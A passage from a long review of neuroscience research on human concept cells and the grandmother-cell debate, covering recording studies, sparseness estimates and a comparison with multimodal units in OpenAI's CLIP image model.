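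The researchers worked with nine patients over 21 sessions and recorded 384 single cells and 353 multiunit groups, 737 in all. For each session they picked two people, at least one of whom had produced a response in screening, and wrote two short stories about each. In five sessions they used places instead. Each story used four pictures, each with a spoken sentence, to give the time, place, person and what happened. In one story, the narrator visits the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas and runs into the actor Jackie Chan, who likes the narrator's colourful shirt. After seeing all four stories, patients saw the first picture of each and had 12 seconds to tell the rest. Patients went through the whole procedure 10 to 15 times.

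Of the 737 cells, 33 responded more strongly to one of the two people or places during learning. Only one of those 33 also responded differently in the two stories. The researchers could analyse 22 of the 33 during recall. Sixteen responded differently depending on the person or place, and none responded differently depending on the story. Cells that had been unresponsive at first did not start to fire for a particular person in a particular story.

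A test can fail to find a difference simply because it is weak. The researchers therefore also checked whether the responses to the two stories were close enough to count as statistically equivalent, and in at least 95% of cases they were. Then they gave a program the firing of every cell and group in a session and had it guess what the patient was seeing or recalling:

| What the program had to identify | During learning | During recall | By guessing |
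|---|---|---|---|
| Which person or place | 84% | 75% | 50% |
| Which of the two stories | 46% | 45% | 50% |
| Both at once | 39% | 40% | 25% |

The bottom row doesn't show even modest success at telling the four stories apart, because a program that gets the person right 84% of the time and guesses the story would get both right about 42% of the time.

Rey and colleagues conclude that the human hippocampus builds a memory by activating several groups of cells together. The group for the friend would fire along with the group for the café in one memory and with the group for the station in the other. This fits the result of Ison and colleagues, because a cell can start responding to a second thing without changing its response to the first.

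The researchers chose people and places because a recorded cell responded to them, but they could not choose stories this way. They recorded an average of about 35 cells and groups of cells per session. If the hippocampus has cells that each respond to very few particular episodes, a sample this small would probably include none for the four stories used. The study is therefore good evidence that the responses to a person don't depend on the story, but weaker evidence that no other cells represent the story.

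Rey and colleagues acknowledge further limits. They used the same picture of the person in both stories, but the results were similar during recall, when patients didn't see it. All the people and places were familiar. The electrodes can't show which part of the hippocampus a cell belongs to, which is a drawback compared with animal studies.

### Comparing one thing with another

A concept cell's response depends on what the patient is thinking about. In *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021) asked 12 patients a question such as "Bigger?", showed them two pictures one after the other, and had them choose the picture that answered the question. The researchers identified 61 concept cells, each of which responded to one of the four pictures in use and to questions that contained its name.

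One of these cells responded to a picture of a tie. When a picture of a strawberry followed, the cell fired again while the strawberry was on screen, about 400 milliseconds later than it would have fired to the tie. Thirty-three of the 61 cells behaved like this. They stopped doing so when patients saw the same kinds of sequences but only had to count red crosses on the screen, or when patients had to compare both pictures with a third item named in the question. If that third item was the tie, some cells fired during both pictures, although neither showed a tie.

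The effect appeared only when the question was about the things themselves, such as which was bigger or more expensive, and not when it was about which picture was brighter. A researcher who knew only what was on the screen might have concluded that the cell responded to ties and strawberries. The results make more sense if the cell responds to the idea of a tie, whether that idea comes from a picture, a word or the patient's own thoughts.

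### Faces that look alike

Not everyone accepts that responses in this region concern identity or meaning. In 2025, Cao and colleagues reported cells in the human amygdala and hippocampus that respond to faces with similar visual features. They measured similarity with a deep neural network, which converts each face into a list of numbers. Faces with similar lists lie close together in a "feature space". Each "feature neuron" responded to faces from one part of that space, so a cell might respond to several celebrities because they look alike, even if the patient's memory does not connect them.

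Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that the study showed each picture only once and counted a response if it was two standard deviations above the background, so many of the responses could be false. The 2005 criterion was five standard deviations. If background firing followed a bell curve, about one picture in 44 would pass the two-standard-deviation test by chance, compared with one in several million for the 2005 test. Real spike counts don't follow a bell curve, particularly in cells that rarely fire, but the lower threshold is certainly easier to pass. Arruda and Quian Quiroga also describe the response regions as arbitrary and convoluted, with weak responses inside them and strong ones outside.

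They also object that cells that responded to a single identity did so after 438 milliseconds, which is too late for the early stages of vision. This counts against the idea that the cells help people to see faces. But a late response can still depend on how a face looks, so visual resemblance could still determine which faces the cells respond to.

The two explanations are hard to tell apart because people who look alike may also be connected in a patient's mind. Even the Sydney Opera House example is ambiguous, since the patient presumably mistook the temple for the opera house because they look similar. Arruda and Quian Quiroga offer a better case, a cell that responded to the actor Mr. T, to his written name, and to Dolph Lundgren. The two men look nothing alike, but both played opponents in the *Rocky* films. The cell didn't respond to Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky.

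Written names provide the most general test, because visual similarity between faces can't explain a response to a name. Niediek and colleagues found 314 cells and groups of cells that responded to exactly one picture, and 86 of them also responded to the name. Facial features are an implausible explanation for those 86. The other 228 could include cells that respond to appearance, so both accounts may be right about different cells.

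### Cells for a single episode

In *Hippocampal neurons code individual episodic memories in humans* (2023), Kolibius, Roux and colleagues looked for the kind of cell that Rey and colleagues later failed to find. In their first experiment, 16 patients saw an animal with two other pictures, such as a famous face and a place, and imagined a story that connected them. Later they saw the animal alone and tried to remember the other two pictures. Blocks contained about 20 of these episodes, and patients learned and recalled each one only once.

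For each cell, the researchers calculated how far its firing rose above its own average while the patient imagined a story and again while the patient recalled it, then multiplied the two figures. They counted a cell as episode-specific if the product was higher than 99% of the values from shuffling the episodes and if firing was clearly raised both times. In the first experiment, 136 of 585 hippocampal cells met both criteria, significantly more than expected by chance, and 117 of them did so for only one episode. The 136 include some false positives, since each episode gave a cell another chance to pass.

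Concept cells could produce the same pattern. A cell that responds to a famous actor would fire when the patient imagined a story about him and again when the patient remembered it. If he appeared in only one story, the cell would look episode-specific. The first experiment excluded cells that responded to the animal but not those that responded to the other pictures. In a second experiment, with 14 more patients, Kolibius and colleagues showed every picture six times afterwards to find out what each cell responded to. When they excluded responses to the pictures themselves, 38 of 216 cells still qualified as episode-specific, again more than chance would predict.

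Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that patients may have reactivated the same concept on both occasions, and that with one trial of each, the reliability of the match is unknown. The second experiment only partly answers this. Someone who imagines a story may set it in their own kitchen, and a cell that responds to the kitchen would fire both times although no picture showed one. Kolibius and colleagues defend the single trial on the grounds that people form memories of events after one experience, and that recalling a memory repeatedly may change the cells involved. That is a reasonable defence of the design, but it doesn't rule out that the cells respond to a concept the patient imagined both times, such as the kitchen.

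Another result complicates the link with memory. Patients forgot fewer episodes than they remembered, and when the researchers adjusted for this, they found no significant difference between the numbers of episode-specific cells for remembered and forgotten episodes.

Independent evidence supports the same view, however. *Two kinds of memory signals in neurons of the human hippocampus* describes patients who saw a series of words, some repeated. Some activity, found in several brain regions, indicated only whether a word was new or repeated. Activity specific to particular words was sparse and appeared only in the hippocampus.

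The experiments with four stories and with dozens of imagined episodes don't directly contradict each other. Rey and colleagues used only four stories per session, which gave them fewer chances to find a cell that responds to a single episode. A better test would combine the two designs by having patients repeatedly recall each of many episodes that share the same people. So far, the evidence that some cells respond to a person in any story is much stronger than the evidence that no cells respond to single episodes.

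### Whether only humans have them

Quian Quiroga now argues that only humans store memories this way. According to Hospital del Mar's *The way we remember is the basis of human intelligence* (2026), his institute's announcement of an article in *Neuron*, other animals store a stimulus more or less directly in the hippocampus, whereas the human brain takes longer and first gives the stimulus a meaning. He attributes the difference to language, which leads people to think in words more than in images. Abstract memories are less faithful to what happened but make it easier to draw analogies and inferences, and he considers this the mechanism behind human intelligence.

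In Ellipse's *Concept cells, the basis of our humanity*, he bases the argument partly on nobody having found concept cells in another species in 20 years. He says "I think it's because they don't exist", but calls this "my hypothesis". The 2014 review, which he co-wrote, however, considered it likely that similar representations exist in other animals to some degree. It described cells in one face-selective area of the monkey brain, which respond to particular individuals from any angle, as the closest match so far.

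Some of the missing evidence would be hard to get because monkeys cannot read a name or report whom they recognised. Laboratory animals also usually learn a task through long training with rewards, whereas patients already have decades of memories about the people in the pictures. Rey and colleagues call for experiments that use the same or similar tasks in different species. Until those are done, researchers cannot rule out that the observed differences come partly from the methods.

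### Whether the brain uses the response

All these experiments measured what happened in a cell while a person saw, thought or remembered. None silenced a concept cell to find out what the person could no longer do. They therefore show much more about what the cells respond to than about what effects those responses have.

In the experiment that came closest to testing an effect of the cells' firing, patients controlled a picture with their thoughts. A computer showed an even blend of two images, each with its own responsive cells, and patients could make one image clearer by changing how those cells fired. The firing therefore carries enough information to control something, but the researchers' software connected the cells to the picture. The experiment did not show what the cells' own targets in the brain do with the spikes they receive.

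Surgery like H.M.'s removes every cell in a region, whatever they respond to. Its effects support the claim that the medial temporal lobe is necessary for new memories, but they can't show that concept cells in particular are necessary, or that losing the ones for Jennifer Aniston would affect memories of her and leave other memories intact.

The recordings are also a biased sample. Doctors choose where the electrodes go, the patients all have severe epilepsy, and a typical session lasts about half an hour. Researchers find a concept cell only if one of roughly 100 pictures makes it fire, and those pictures mostly show things the patient knows well. The Aniston cell may also respond to things the researchers didn't show the patient.

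Silencing the single cell being recorded might not show whether the brain relies on cells that respond to one person. Researchers generally assume that many cells respond to the same person. If so, the patient might notice nothing when one is silenced, even if the brain relies on the group. A conclusive experiment would have to silence most of the cells that respond to one person while sparing the rest. Shutting down a small patch of tissue would not achieve this, because neighbouring cells respond to unrelated things.

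## The dispute over grandmother cells

A grandmother cell is a hypothetical cell that stands for one complex thing, such as someone's grandmother, and for nothing else. The name comes from a story about silencing all the cells for one person and sparing the rest, an experiment that nobody can do on concept cells. Most neuroscientists reject the idea, but a few defend it, and the discovery of the Jennifer Aniston cell gave them new evidence. Since then, the dispute has been partly about how brains work and partly about how many things a cell can respond to and still count as a grandmother cell.

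### Eighteen thousand cells for one mother

Around 1969, Jerome Lettvin, a neuroscientist at MIT, told his students a story about a neurosurgeon named Akakhi Akakhievitch. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) reprints a version of it. In the story, Akakhievitch finds about 18,000 cells that respond only to a mother, from any angle and even in caricature. He removes all such cells from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of a Philip Roth novel. Portnoy still knows what a mother is and remembers the blintzes he ate on Thursdays, but he has no idea who cooked them because he has lost the concept of his own mother. Akakhievitch then turns to grandmother cells.

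Lettvin's original story involved thousands of cells, not one cell per person. Gross's definition also allows many cells for one grandmother, provided they all respond to the same thing, and he notes that losing one or two of them might then make no difference. Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept* includes the thousands of cells when it retells Lettvin's story, but its title suggests that one cell is enough.

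Unknown to Lettvin, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had already seriously proposed such cells in a 1967 book, calling them gnostic units. Hubel and Wiesel had found cells in the visual system that respond to progressively more complex patterns, and Konorski extended this progression to cells that respond to a face, a hand or a place. Monkeys with damage to the inferotemporal cortex had trouble telling objects apart by sight, and some human patients with brain damage could no longer recognise faces. Konorski therefore predicted that the units for each class of thing would be grouped in their own area.

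Gross and his colleagues soon found cells in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys that respond to faces and hands. Konorski took this as confirmation, but the cells matched his proposal only loosely. Most face cells respond to several faces, more strongly to some than to others, which led Gross to think that groups of cells represent a face together.

In a 1972 paper proposing a "neuron doctrine" for perception, Horace Barlow took a position between two older extremes. William James had imagined a single "pontifical" cell to which consciousness is attached, and Charles Sherrington had described the brain as "a million-fold democracy". Barlow thought one cell could not represent every aspect of what a person sees, but a small number together could. He called them cardinal cells, because cardinals rank below popes and there are more of them.

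### What counts as one thing

By the time researchers found the Aniston cell, most neuroscientists and psychologists had accepted distributed representations. In 2009 the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued that highly selective cells are compatible with localist models and cast doubt on distributed ones. In *Discover*, Zimmer (2009) described Bowers's paper as a call to take Akakhievitch seriously.

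Psychologists usually describe James McClelland and David Rumelhart's 1981 interactive activation model of reading as localist. It has units for letter strokes, units for letters and, at the top, one unit for each word. The written word "blur" strongly activates its own unit and weakly activates the unit for "blue", which shares three of its letters. A unit can therefore respond to several words but code for only one. Bowers made the same distinction for cells, writing that what matters is "whether the neuron codes for more than one thing", not whether it responds to several things.

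McClelland disagreed with this use of his model. He and Plaut pointed out that a layer of units is localist only relative to a particular set of things. The letter units are localist for letters but distributed for words, because "time" activates four of them and each also takes part in many other words. Researchers therefore have to specify what a group of cells is supposed to represent before they can say whether it is localist.

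They also accused Bowers of confusing knowledge with activity. In the reading model, the knowledge that "time" is a word is stored only in the connections between one word unit and its letters, so removing that unit erases that knowledge. But when the model reads "time", the units for similar words also become active, so the activity is spread out even though the knowledge is in one place. Bowers's evidence came from recordings of activity, so it could not establish where a brain stores its knowledge of a face.

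Plaut and McClelland's main objection concerned the phrase "one thing". Their example, a harder case than a grandmother, was the piece of toast that Bowers might have eaten on the morning of 28 February 2009. He would never have seen it before, so he could not have had a cell for it. He would have recognised it because he had seen other toast, so the cell would have to stand for toast in general. But toast can be rye or white, buttered or burnt, and however many varieties a localist gives their own cells, some distinction that matters in some situation will be missing. The localist could instead give every past piece of toast its own cell and let all of them contribute to recognising the next one, but then the knowledge is spread over many cells and the theory is no longer localist.

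Plaut and McClelland think overlapping patterns solve the problem. Two slices of toast activate mostly the same cells, and the cells that differ represent the differences between the slices. With experience, the patterns for things a person needs to tell apart can come to overlap less.

Bowers, in *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*, repeats his 2010 answer that a grandmother cell stands for a class of familiar things that a person treats as equivalent. Someone who cannot tell one tulip from another needs only a cell for tulips. The particular look of each tulip may come from other active cells at all levels of the visual system.

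This handles the toast example reasonably well, because it ties the number of cells to what a person can identify. It also narrows the disagreement to whether the brain has a tulip cell. If the look of each tulip depends on many cells, most of what a person sees has a distributed representation on Bowers's theory too, and the tulip cell only identifies the flower as a tulip.

### Strangers' faces in a monkey's brain

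In 2017 Chang and Tsao published a study of face cells in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys. They described each face by its position in a "face space" with 50 dimensions and found that individual cells responded to single dimensions of this space. Such a cell cannot identify a face by itself. If faces had only two coordinates, for example, a cell that responded to the first would respond identically to the faces (3, 5) and (3, −2), and a second cell would be needed to tell them apart. In the monkeys, the responses of about 200 cells were enough to specify a face. Chang and Tsao concluded that single cells do not encode individual faces, and Quian Quiroga wrote in a commentary that this might end the dispute about grandmother cells in the visual cortex.

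Bowers replied that they had run the wrong experiment. The monkeys saw unfamiliar human faces, and no theory predicts that a monkey has a cell for a human stranger. Tsao had also said in an interview that a brain cannot have a cell for each of the world's six billion people. Bowers agrees but says nobody ever claimed it could, since the theory covers only people one knows. He made the case again with Martin and Gale in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*.

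Bowers is right about the experiment. A fair test would record from the same area while monkeys looked at individuals they had known for years. He also has some evidence in his favour, since Gross reports that cells in this area can become very specific to arbitrary objects after training. But a monkey's brain must be able to represent faces it has never seen, and Chang and Tsao's result suggests how. If the same code also works for familiar faces, the area doesn't need dedicated cells, though we can't infer from responses to strangers whether it has them anyway.

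A common argument against grandmother cells is that they waste capacity, because a distributed code can distinguish far more things with the same number of cells. Collins and Jin, in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, accept this for representing current input, since a brain must be able to represent scenes it has never encountered. They reject it for memory, where the synapses that store the information limit capacity. In their example, a distributed memory model by John Hopfield, with 1,000 cells and almost a million synapses, starts to perform noticeably worse at about 250 memories. Another design connects one dedicated cell per memory to the same 1,000 cells. With 500 dedicated cells, it stores 500 memories using about as many synapses. Dedicating a cell to each memory is therefore not wasteful in principle, although this design still needs the 1,000 cells,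 with their distributed code, to deliver the input.

### How many things a cell responds to

Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010), in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, also replied to Bowers, but they doubted that anyone could apply labels such as "localist" cleanly to real data. They saw grandmother cells and distributed codes as parts of one continuum and proposed measuring sparseness instead. They expected distributed codes in the primary sensory areas and sparser, more invariant ones in higher areas. Quian Quiroga accepts that concept cells are very sparse, but not that each one stands for a single thing.

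His view relies partly on an estimate from 2006. In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues used recordings of 1,425 cells and groups of cells from 34 sessions with 11 patients. They defined a cell's sparseness as the fraction of all the things a person knows that it responds to. Before looking at the data, they treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. They used the number of pictures that had produced a response in each session to calculate how probable each value was, then averaged the results across sessions. With a strict response criterion of five standard deviations, the most probable value was 0.23% and the mean was 0.54%; with three standard deviations, they were 0.70% and 1.2%. They concluded that the true value most likely lies between 0.2% and 1%.

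Small percentages still mean large numbers here. Waydo and colleagues assumed a billion cells in the medial temporal lobe and between 10,000 and 30,000 things that an adult can recognise:

| Sparseness | Cells that respond to one thing | Things to which one cell responds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23% | 2.3 million | 23 to 69 |
| 0.54% | 5.4 million | 54 to 162 |

Later authors, such as Plaut and McClelland, often quote about 2 million cells per thing together with 50 to 150 things per cell. However, the paper gives 2 million cells for its lower estimate and 50 to 150 things for its higher one.

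Bowers suggested that the 50 to 150 things a cell responds to might all be pictures of the same person. Plaut and McClelland replied that this misreads the measure. If a cell that responds to 0.2% of the things a patient knows responded to only one thing, the patient would know only 500 things.

The estimate could be too low or too high. If some of the recorded cells play no part in recognising objects, the rest must respond more often than the average. When Waydo and colleagues left out half of the unresponsive cells, the mean rose from 0.54% to 0.9%. But electrodes miss cells that stay silent, and researchers choose pictures that the patient knows well, which makes responses more likely. Waydo and colleagues considered these two biases more important and called their result an upper bound.

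A short calculation shows why a cell that responds to many things can look like a grandmother cell. Suppose a patient knows 20,000 things and a cell responds to 0.5% of them, or 100 things. An experimenter shows the patient pictures of 100 of the 20,000 things, chosen at random.

- The chance that the cell responds to none of them is 0.995 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 61%. It therefore responds to at least one with a probability of 39%.
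- The chance that it responds to exactly one is 100 × 0.005 × 0.995⁹⁹, or about 30%.
- Of the cells like this that respond at all, 30 in 39, or 77%, respond to exactly one picture.

If each responsive cell responds to 100 things, more than three quarters of these cells would still appear to stand for only one. The experimenter would need to show about 600 more things to have a 95% chance of seeing such a cell respond to a second one. The 2005 study showed each thing six times, for one second each time. At that rate, showing 600 more would take an hour without a pause.

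### Cells that are almost silent

The calculation assumes, as Waydo and colleagues did, that every cell is equally sparse, but their figures suggest that sparseness varies. An average session tested 42 cells or groups of cells with 88 pictures. A sparseness of 0.54% predicts that about 16 of the 42 would respond to at least one picture, but only about eight did. The number of pictures that produced a response was close to the prediction, so those eight must have responded to more pictures, on average, than predicted.

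Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, therefore fitted a model with two groups of cells. They used later data from the hippocampus, with 1,194 cells or groups of cells and an average of 97 pictures per session. The best single value for all of them was 0.26%. The better model put 6% of them in a group that responds to 2.6% of things and 94% in a group that responds to 0.1%. Applying the same arithmetic as above to these values gives the predictions in the last two columns:

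| Pictures that produced a response | Number observed | One group | Two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,019 | 928 | 1,024 |
| One | 113 | 234 | 113 |
| Two to four | 54 | 32 | 49 |
| Five or more | 8 | 0 | 8 |

With one group, the model cannot explain both the many silent cells and the few that respond to five or more pictures. With two groups, it fits the data from the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex well, the amygdala less well and the parahippocampal cortex badly. Many of the recordings mix the spikes of several cells. When Magyar and Collins allowed for this, the estimate for the larger group fell to about 0.06%.

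A typical cell in the hippocampus is thus much more selective than the cells researchers usually notice. Magyar and Collins still thought that 0.06% was far too high for one thing per cell. At that rate, if someone knows a million things, counting individual memories, each cell would respond to about 600 of them. The cells could stand for fewer things if a picture brings several to mind at once. A photograph of Aniston might call up an episode of *Friends*, and a cell for that episode would then look like a cell for Aniston. The number of things active at once multiplied by the number of things per cell has to be about 600, but the data cannot determine either number on its own.

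In an earlier, more favourable analysis of the 2005 data, Collins and Jin argued that the sparser group could distinguish 100,000 things or more, enough for true grandmother cells. One of their inputs is doubtful, because they took 51 as the number of cells that responded to a single picture. It is actually the number that passed the 2005 study's test for invariance, including some that responded to two different people or things. The later data support their finding of two groups without relying on that figure.

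Collins and Jin's optimism rested mostly on cells that electrodes do not detect. An electrode may have more than 100 cells within range and pick up fewer than five, and they thought there might be 30 times as many cells as researchers report. If the missing cells belonged to the almost silent group, the average share of things that a cell in that group responds to would fall from 0.1% to about 0.003%, or one in 30,000. For someone who recognises 30,000 things, that is about one thing per cell. But the missing cells might do something else. Magyar and Collins suggest, for example, that cells that seldom respond to famous people might respond more often to music.

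Statistics like these also depend on how independent the responses are. *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates* (Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno, 2021) reported that different stimuli tend to activate similar sets of cells in many areas of the monkey cortex, which can make a code look sparser than it is. Waydo and colleagues found no significant correlations between the human cells they studied, but that is a different test. The size of the effect in the human hippocampus can't be inferred from the monkey result.

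### A useful failure

The philosopher of science Barwich proposed giving up the term "grandmother cell" in *The Value of Failure in Science* (2019). She objects that the term began as a joke and never acquired a fixed technical meaning, but she does not claim that anyone has disproved grandmother cells. It was unclear whether such a cell would respond only to the sight of a grandmother or also to the smell of her cooking, and whether it would respond to one's own grandmother or to any. The term also described a result without explaining how a cell comes to respond that way.

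Barwich thinks researchers can learn from the grandmother cell idea by treating it openly as a failure, because this exposes the accompanying assumption that the brain recognises things in a fixed series of steps, from edges to shapes to whole objects. She prefers to explain concept cells by sparse coding and learned associations. She cites a cell that responded to Bill Clinton but not to other presidents, cells whose responses followed the patient's judgement when a picture blended two faces, and cells that learned to respond to a new pairing.

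Only the last of these counts much against grandmother cells. A cell that stands for Clinton should not respond to other presidents, and if its firing identifies him, that firing should depend on whom the patient thinks he sees. Barwich also separates grandmother cells from Konorski's gnostic units, which she considers closer to sparse coding. But Gross calls the two ideas "virtually identical", and Konorski based gnostic units directly on the step-by-step scheme that Barwich rejects.

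Roy (2020) replied in a short commentary that concept cells and grandmother cells are the same, because both respond selectively to a complex concept across the senses. Gross describes the original grandmother cell as multimodal, which supports Roy's point about the senses. Roy concludes that any argument against one is also an argument against the other.

His further argument is weaker. He says that a cell with its own meaning cannot belong to a population code, because no single cell in such a code has a meaning. But this is true only by his definition. The cell in the worked example responds to 100 things out of 20,000, so its firing rules out the other 19,900. One cell therefore provides a great deal of information, but other cells are still needed to determine which of the 100 things the patient saw.

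### What evidence could settle

Some of these disagreements are about definitions, so recording every cell in the brain would not settle them. Having two million cells that respond to one person counts against grandmother cells only if the term means a single cell, and neither Lettvin nor Gross used it that way. Whether Roy is right to equate concept cells with grandmother cells also depends on the definition. If a grandmother cell must respond to one person and nothing else, a concept cell that responds to two people is not a grandmother cell.

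Bowers's word "category" raises a similar problem. In a comment on Bowers's post, a contributor to a journal issue he edited objected that a grandmother is one person, not a category, so a cell for a category is by definition not a grandmother cell. Bowers answered that cells can be selective at different levels, some for hands in general and others for Jennifer Aniston.

This flexibility makes the theory hard to refute. The Aniston cell later responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. A critic can count the two actresses as two things, while a defender can say that the cell stands for the cast of *Friends*. To make this less arbitrary, Plaut and McClelland propose measuring "perplexity" as well as sparseness. Perplexity is the degree to which the things a cell responds to are unrelated. A cell that responds to Aniston and Kudrow would score low. Some cells in the rodent hippocampus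 would score higher, because they fire at completely different places in two rooms that look very similar. But researchers would still have to decide what counts as related before seeing the responses.

Other disagreements are about facts. Longer recordings with many more pictures would narrow the estimates of how many things a cell responds to, and better electrodes might show what the silent cells do. Recordings of monkeys looking at familiar faces would test Bowers's actual claim about the visual cortex.

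It is also a factual question whether losing the right cells would remove one person from someone's mind, as it did for Portnoy. *Grandmother cells* (2016), a sceptical article, reports no known case of a patient who lost the ability to recognise only one familiar thing, and cites this as evidence that such cells have no causal role. This evidence is weak because strokes and injuries destroy whole patches of tissue, so we should not expect to find such a patient even if every cell stood for exactly one thing.

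Bowers's review *Grandmother cells and localist representations* (2017) draws on artificial networks, where it is easy to remove chosen units, for clues to why some brain cells are so selective.

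## Multimodal units in the image model CLIP

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) at the AI company OpenAI studied the units of CLIP, a model that learned about pictures from their captions. Their paper, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, reported multimodal units that respond to the same person or character in photographs, drawings and pictures of the written name, and compared them with the human brain cells that respond to Halle Berry or Jennifer Aniston. The units and the cells respond to similar things, but they differ in how their responses arise and what those responses are for.

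### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP has a vision half, which turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text half, which turns a piece of text into a list of the same length. The model compares the two lists by their cosine similarity, which Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, write as a formula:

similarity = (u·v) / (|u| × |v|)

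Here u is the picture's list, v is the text's list, and |u| is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The similarity is 1 if both lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, a picture with the list (3, 4) has a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, to a caption with the list (4, 3), but 0 to a caption with (−4, 3).

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. Kahn (2021) reports in the *Fortune* article *Researchers are peering inside computer brains. What they’ve found will surprise you* that the model learned to predict which of 32,768 pieces of text belonged to a given picture. In this method, called contrastive training, an algorithm adjusts the model's image and text halves so that each picture becomes more similar to its own caption and less similar to the others.

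The trained model can sort pictures into any categories a user chooses. The user writes a sentence for each category, such as "A photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the sentence that best matches the picture.

Goh and colleagues looked at four CLIP models and concentrated on RN50-x4, a mid-sized model whose vision half is a convolutional network. They studied the roughly 2,560 units in its last convolutional layer, where each unit is a whole channel. After this layer, CLIP only combines the different positions in the picture to get the list of numbers that it compares with captions.

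### Finding out what a unit responds to

Goh and colleagues began with feature visualisation, which starts from an arbitrary picture and gradually changes its pixels until it activates a unit very strongly. They also collected the pictures from a large dataset that most activated each unit, and rendered English words as pictures to see which ones each unit responded to. CLIP's vision half receives only pixels, so a unit that responds to a word is responding to the shapes of its letters.

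Feature visualisation works badly for a unit that responds to several kinds of picture, because the result may mix them together or show only one. Goh and colleagues therefore steered it towards a theme, such as faces, logos or text. They trained a simple classifier to recognise the theme from activations in an earlier layer, and then looked for the picture x that maximises:

f(g(x)) + w·(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

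Here g(x) is the list of activations in the earlier layer, f(g(x)) is the activation of the unit under study, and w is the list of the classifier's weights. The gradient ∇f shows how strongly each earlier activation affects the unit, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The second term is therefore large when the picture produces earlier activations that both fit the theme and increase the unit's activation. The resulting pictures show that a face or a logo can activate a unit, but not how often that happens with ordinary pictures.

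The strongest responses are also a poor guide to the weaker ones, which are much more common. For a few units, Goh and colleagues divided the range of activation into equal steps and took the same number of pictures from each. A person then sorted the pictures into categories without knowing how strongly each had activated the unit. They had to check millions of pictures to fill the most extreme steps, whereas a patient with electrodes sees about a hundred in a session.

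### Spider-Man and Donald Trump

The best-known unit in the study is number 244, the Spider-Man unit. It responds to photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes, comics and drawings of the character, the written word "spider", and spiders. Goh and colleagues contrasted it with a unit from Inception v1, an older image network. That unit responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

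"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" reports that Donald Trump was the only person for whom a unit was found in every CLIP model examined. The researchers labelled about 650 pictures by hand to study one such unit. Among pictures that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations, over 90% were related to Trump, including caricatures and effigies. The unit responded more weakly to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, and to political symbols such as "Make America Great Again" hats.

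This 90% means that a very strong activation is good evidence of Trump. It doesn't show whether every picture of Trump activates the unit strongly, because any that hardly activated it would be lost among the huge number of unrelated pictures near zero. To check this, the researchers searched the internet for pictures of 11 people, including Trump, giving a speech at a microphone, and measured the unit's median response to each person. The response roughly matched how closely the researchers themselves would have associated each person with Trump.

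Photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags had the opposite effect, pushing the unit's weighted sum at least four standard deviations below zero. The pattern held when the researchers tested 20 more pictures. But a rectified unit outputs zero for any negative sum, so the rest of the network receives the same value from this unit for a rainbow flag as for any other picture with a negative sum.

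A unit can also respond to different things at different strengths. One unit that responds most strongly to the word "Ghana" reached its highest activations for flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium activations are far more common, and the pictures that produced them were mostly alike in the ethnicity of the people shown. A researcher who looked only at the pictures with the highest activations would call this a unit for a country or region and miss what it usually responds to.

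To estimate how many units have a clear meaning, Goh and colleagues examined a sample of 50. They judged 38 (76%) interpretable and 9 (18%) polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. They could not interpret the other 3 (6%). The 95% confidence interval for the interpretable share is 64% to 88%, which accounts for sampling error but not for the possibility that other people would have judged the same units differently. "Interpretable" is also a looser standard than responding to only one thing, since the Spider-Man unit responds to both the superhero and spiders.

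### People and places without a unit

CLIP has no dedicated unit for the vast majority of people it recognises. It represents them with combinations of units, often units for related things. For example, the Trump unit helps represent Pence. Goh and colleagues also found no unit for Jennifer Aniston, but they found a unit for the television show *Friends* that responds to her.

Models differ in which people they have units for, and the differences seem to depend partly on chance. A person is more likely to have a unit if they appear often in the training data or provoke strong public reactions. OpenAI collected the data in 2019, and the researchers suspect that data from 2016 would also have produced a Hillary Clinton unit. Units for countries vary in a similar way. Every model had a unit for Australia, but some had none for the United Kingdom and seemed to use a unit for Europe instead.

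More strikingly, the researchers found no unit for San Francisco, although OpenAI said in its announcement of the research that CLIP can often recognise that a photograph was taken there, and sometimes even in which neighbourhood. The city also did not seem to break down neatly into units for things like "California" and "city". The researchers believed the information was somewhere in the activations, perhaps as a direction, meaning a pattern across many units.

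Goh and colleagues could trace some other combinations. English has many more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion units, so they looked for the units that contribute most to the match between a picture and a sentence such as "I feel jealous". Jealousy was roughly a success unit plus a grumpiness unit, and boredom was roughly a relaxation unit plus the same grumpiness unit. When they ran the vision half on a blank image and raised the activation of the top unit for each emotion, the match with the emotion word increased.

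This is evidence that CLIP uses these units, and nobody has such evidence for concept cells. In another test, a simple classifier that used an average of three units per category put the right category among its top five guesses for 56.4% of pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. That score is poor for a modern classifier but high for so few units, and it also shows that one unit is seldom enough to identify a category.

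### How the units compare with concept cells

Concept cells and CLIP's multimodal units are most alike in the range of pictures they respond to. The Halle Berry cell and the Spider-Man unit both respond to photographs, drawings and written words. Concept cells also respond to input from other senses, while CLIP's vision half receives only pictures. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* describes a cell in the amygdala that responded to a picture of a banana, the written word and the smell.

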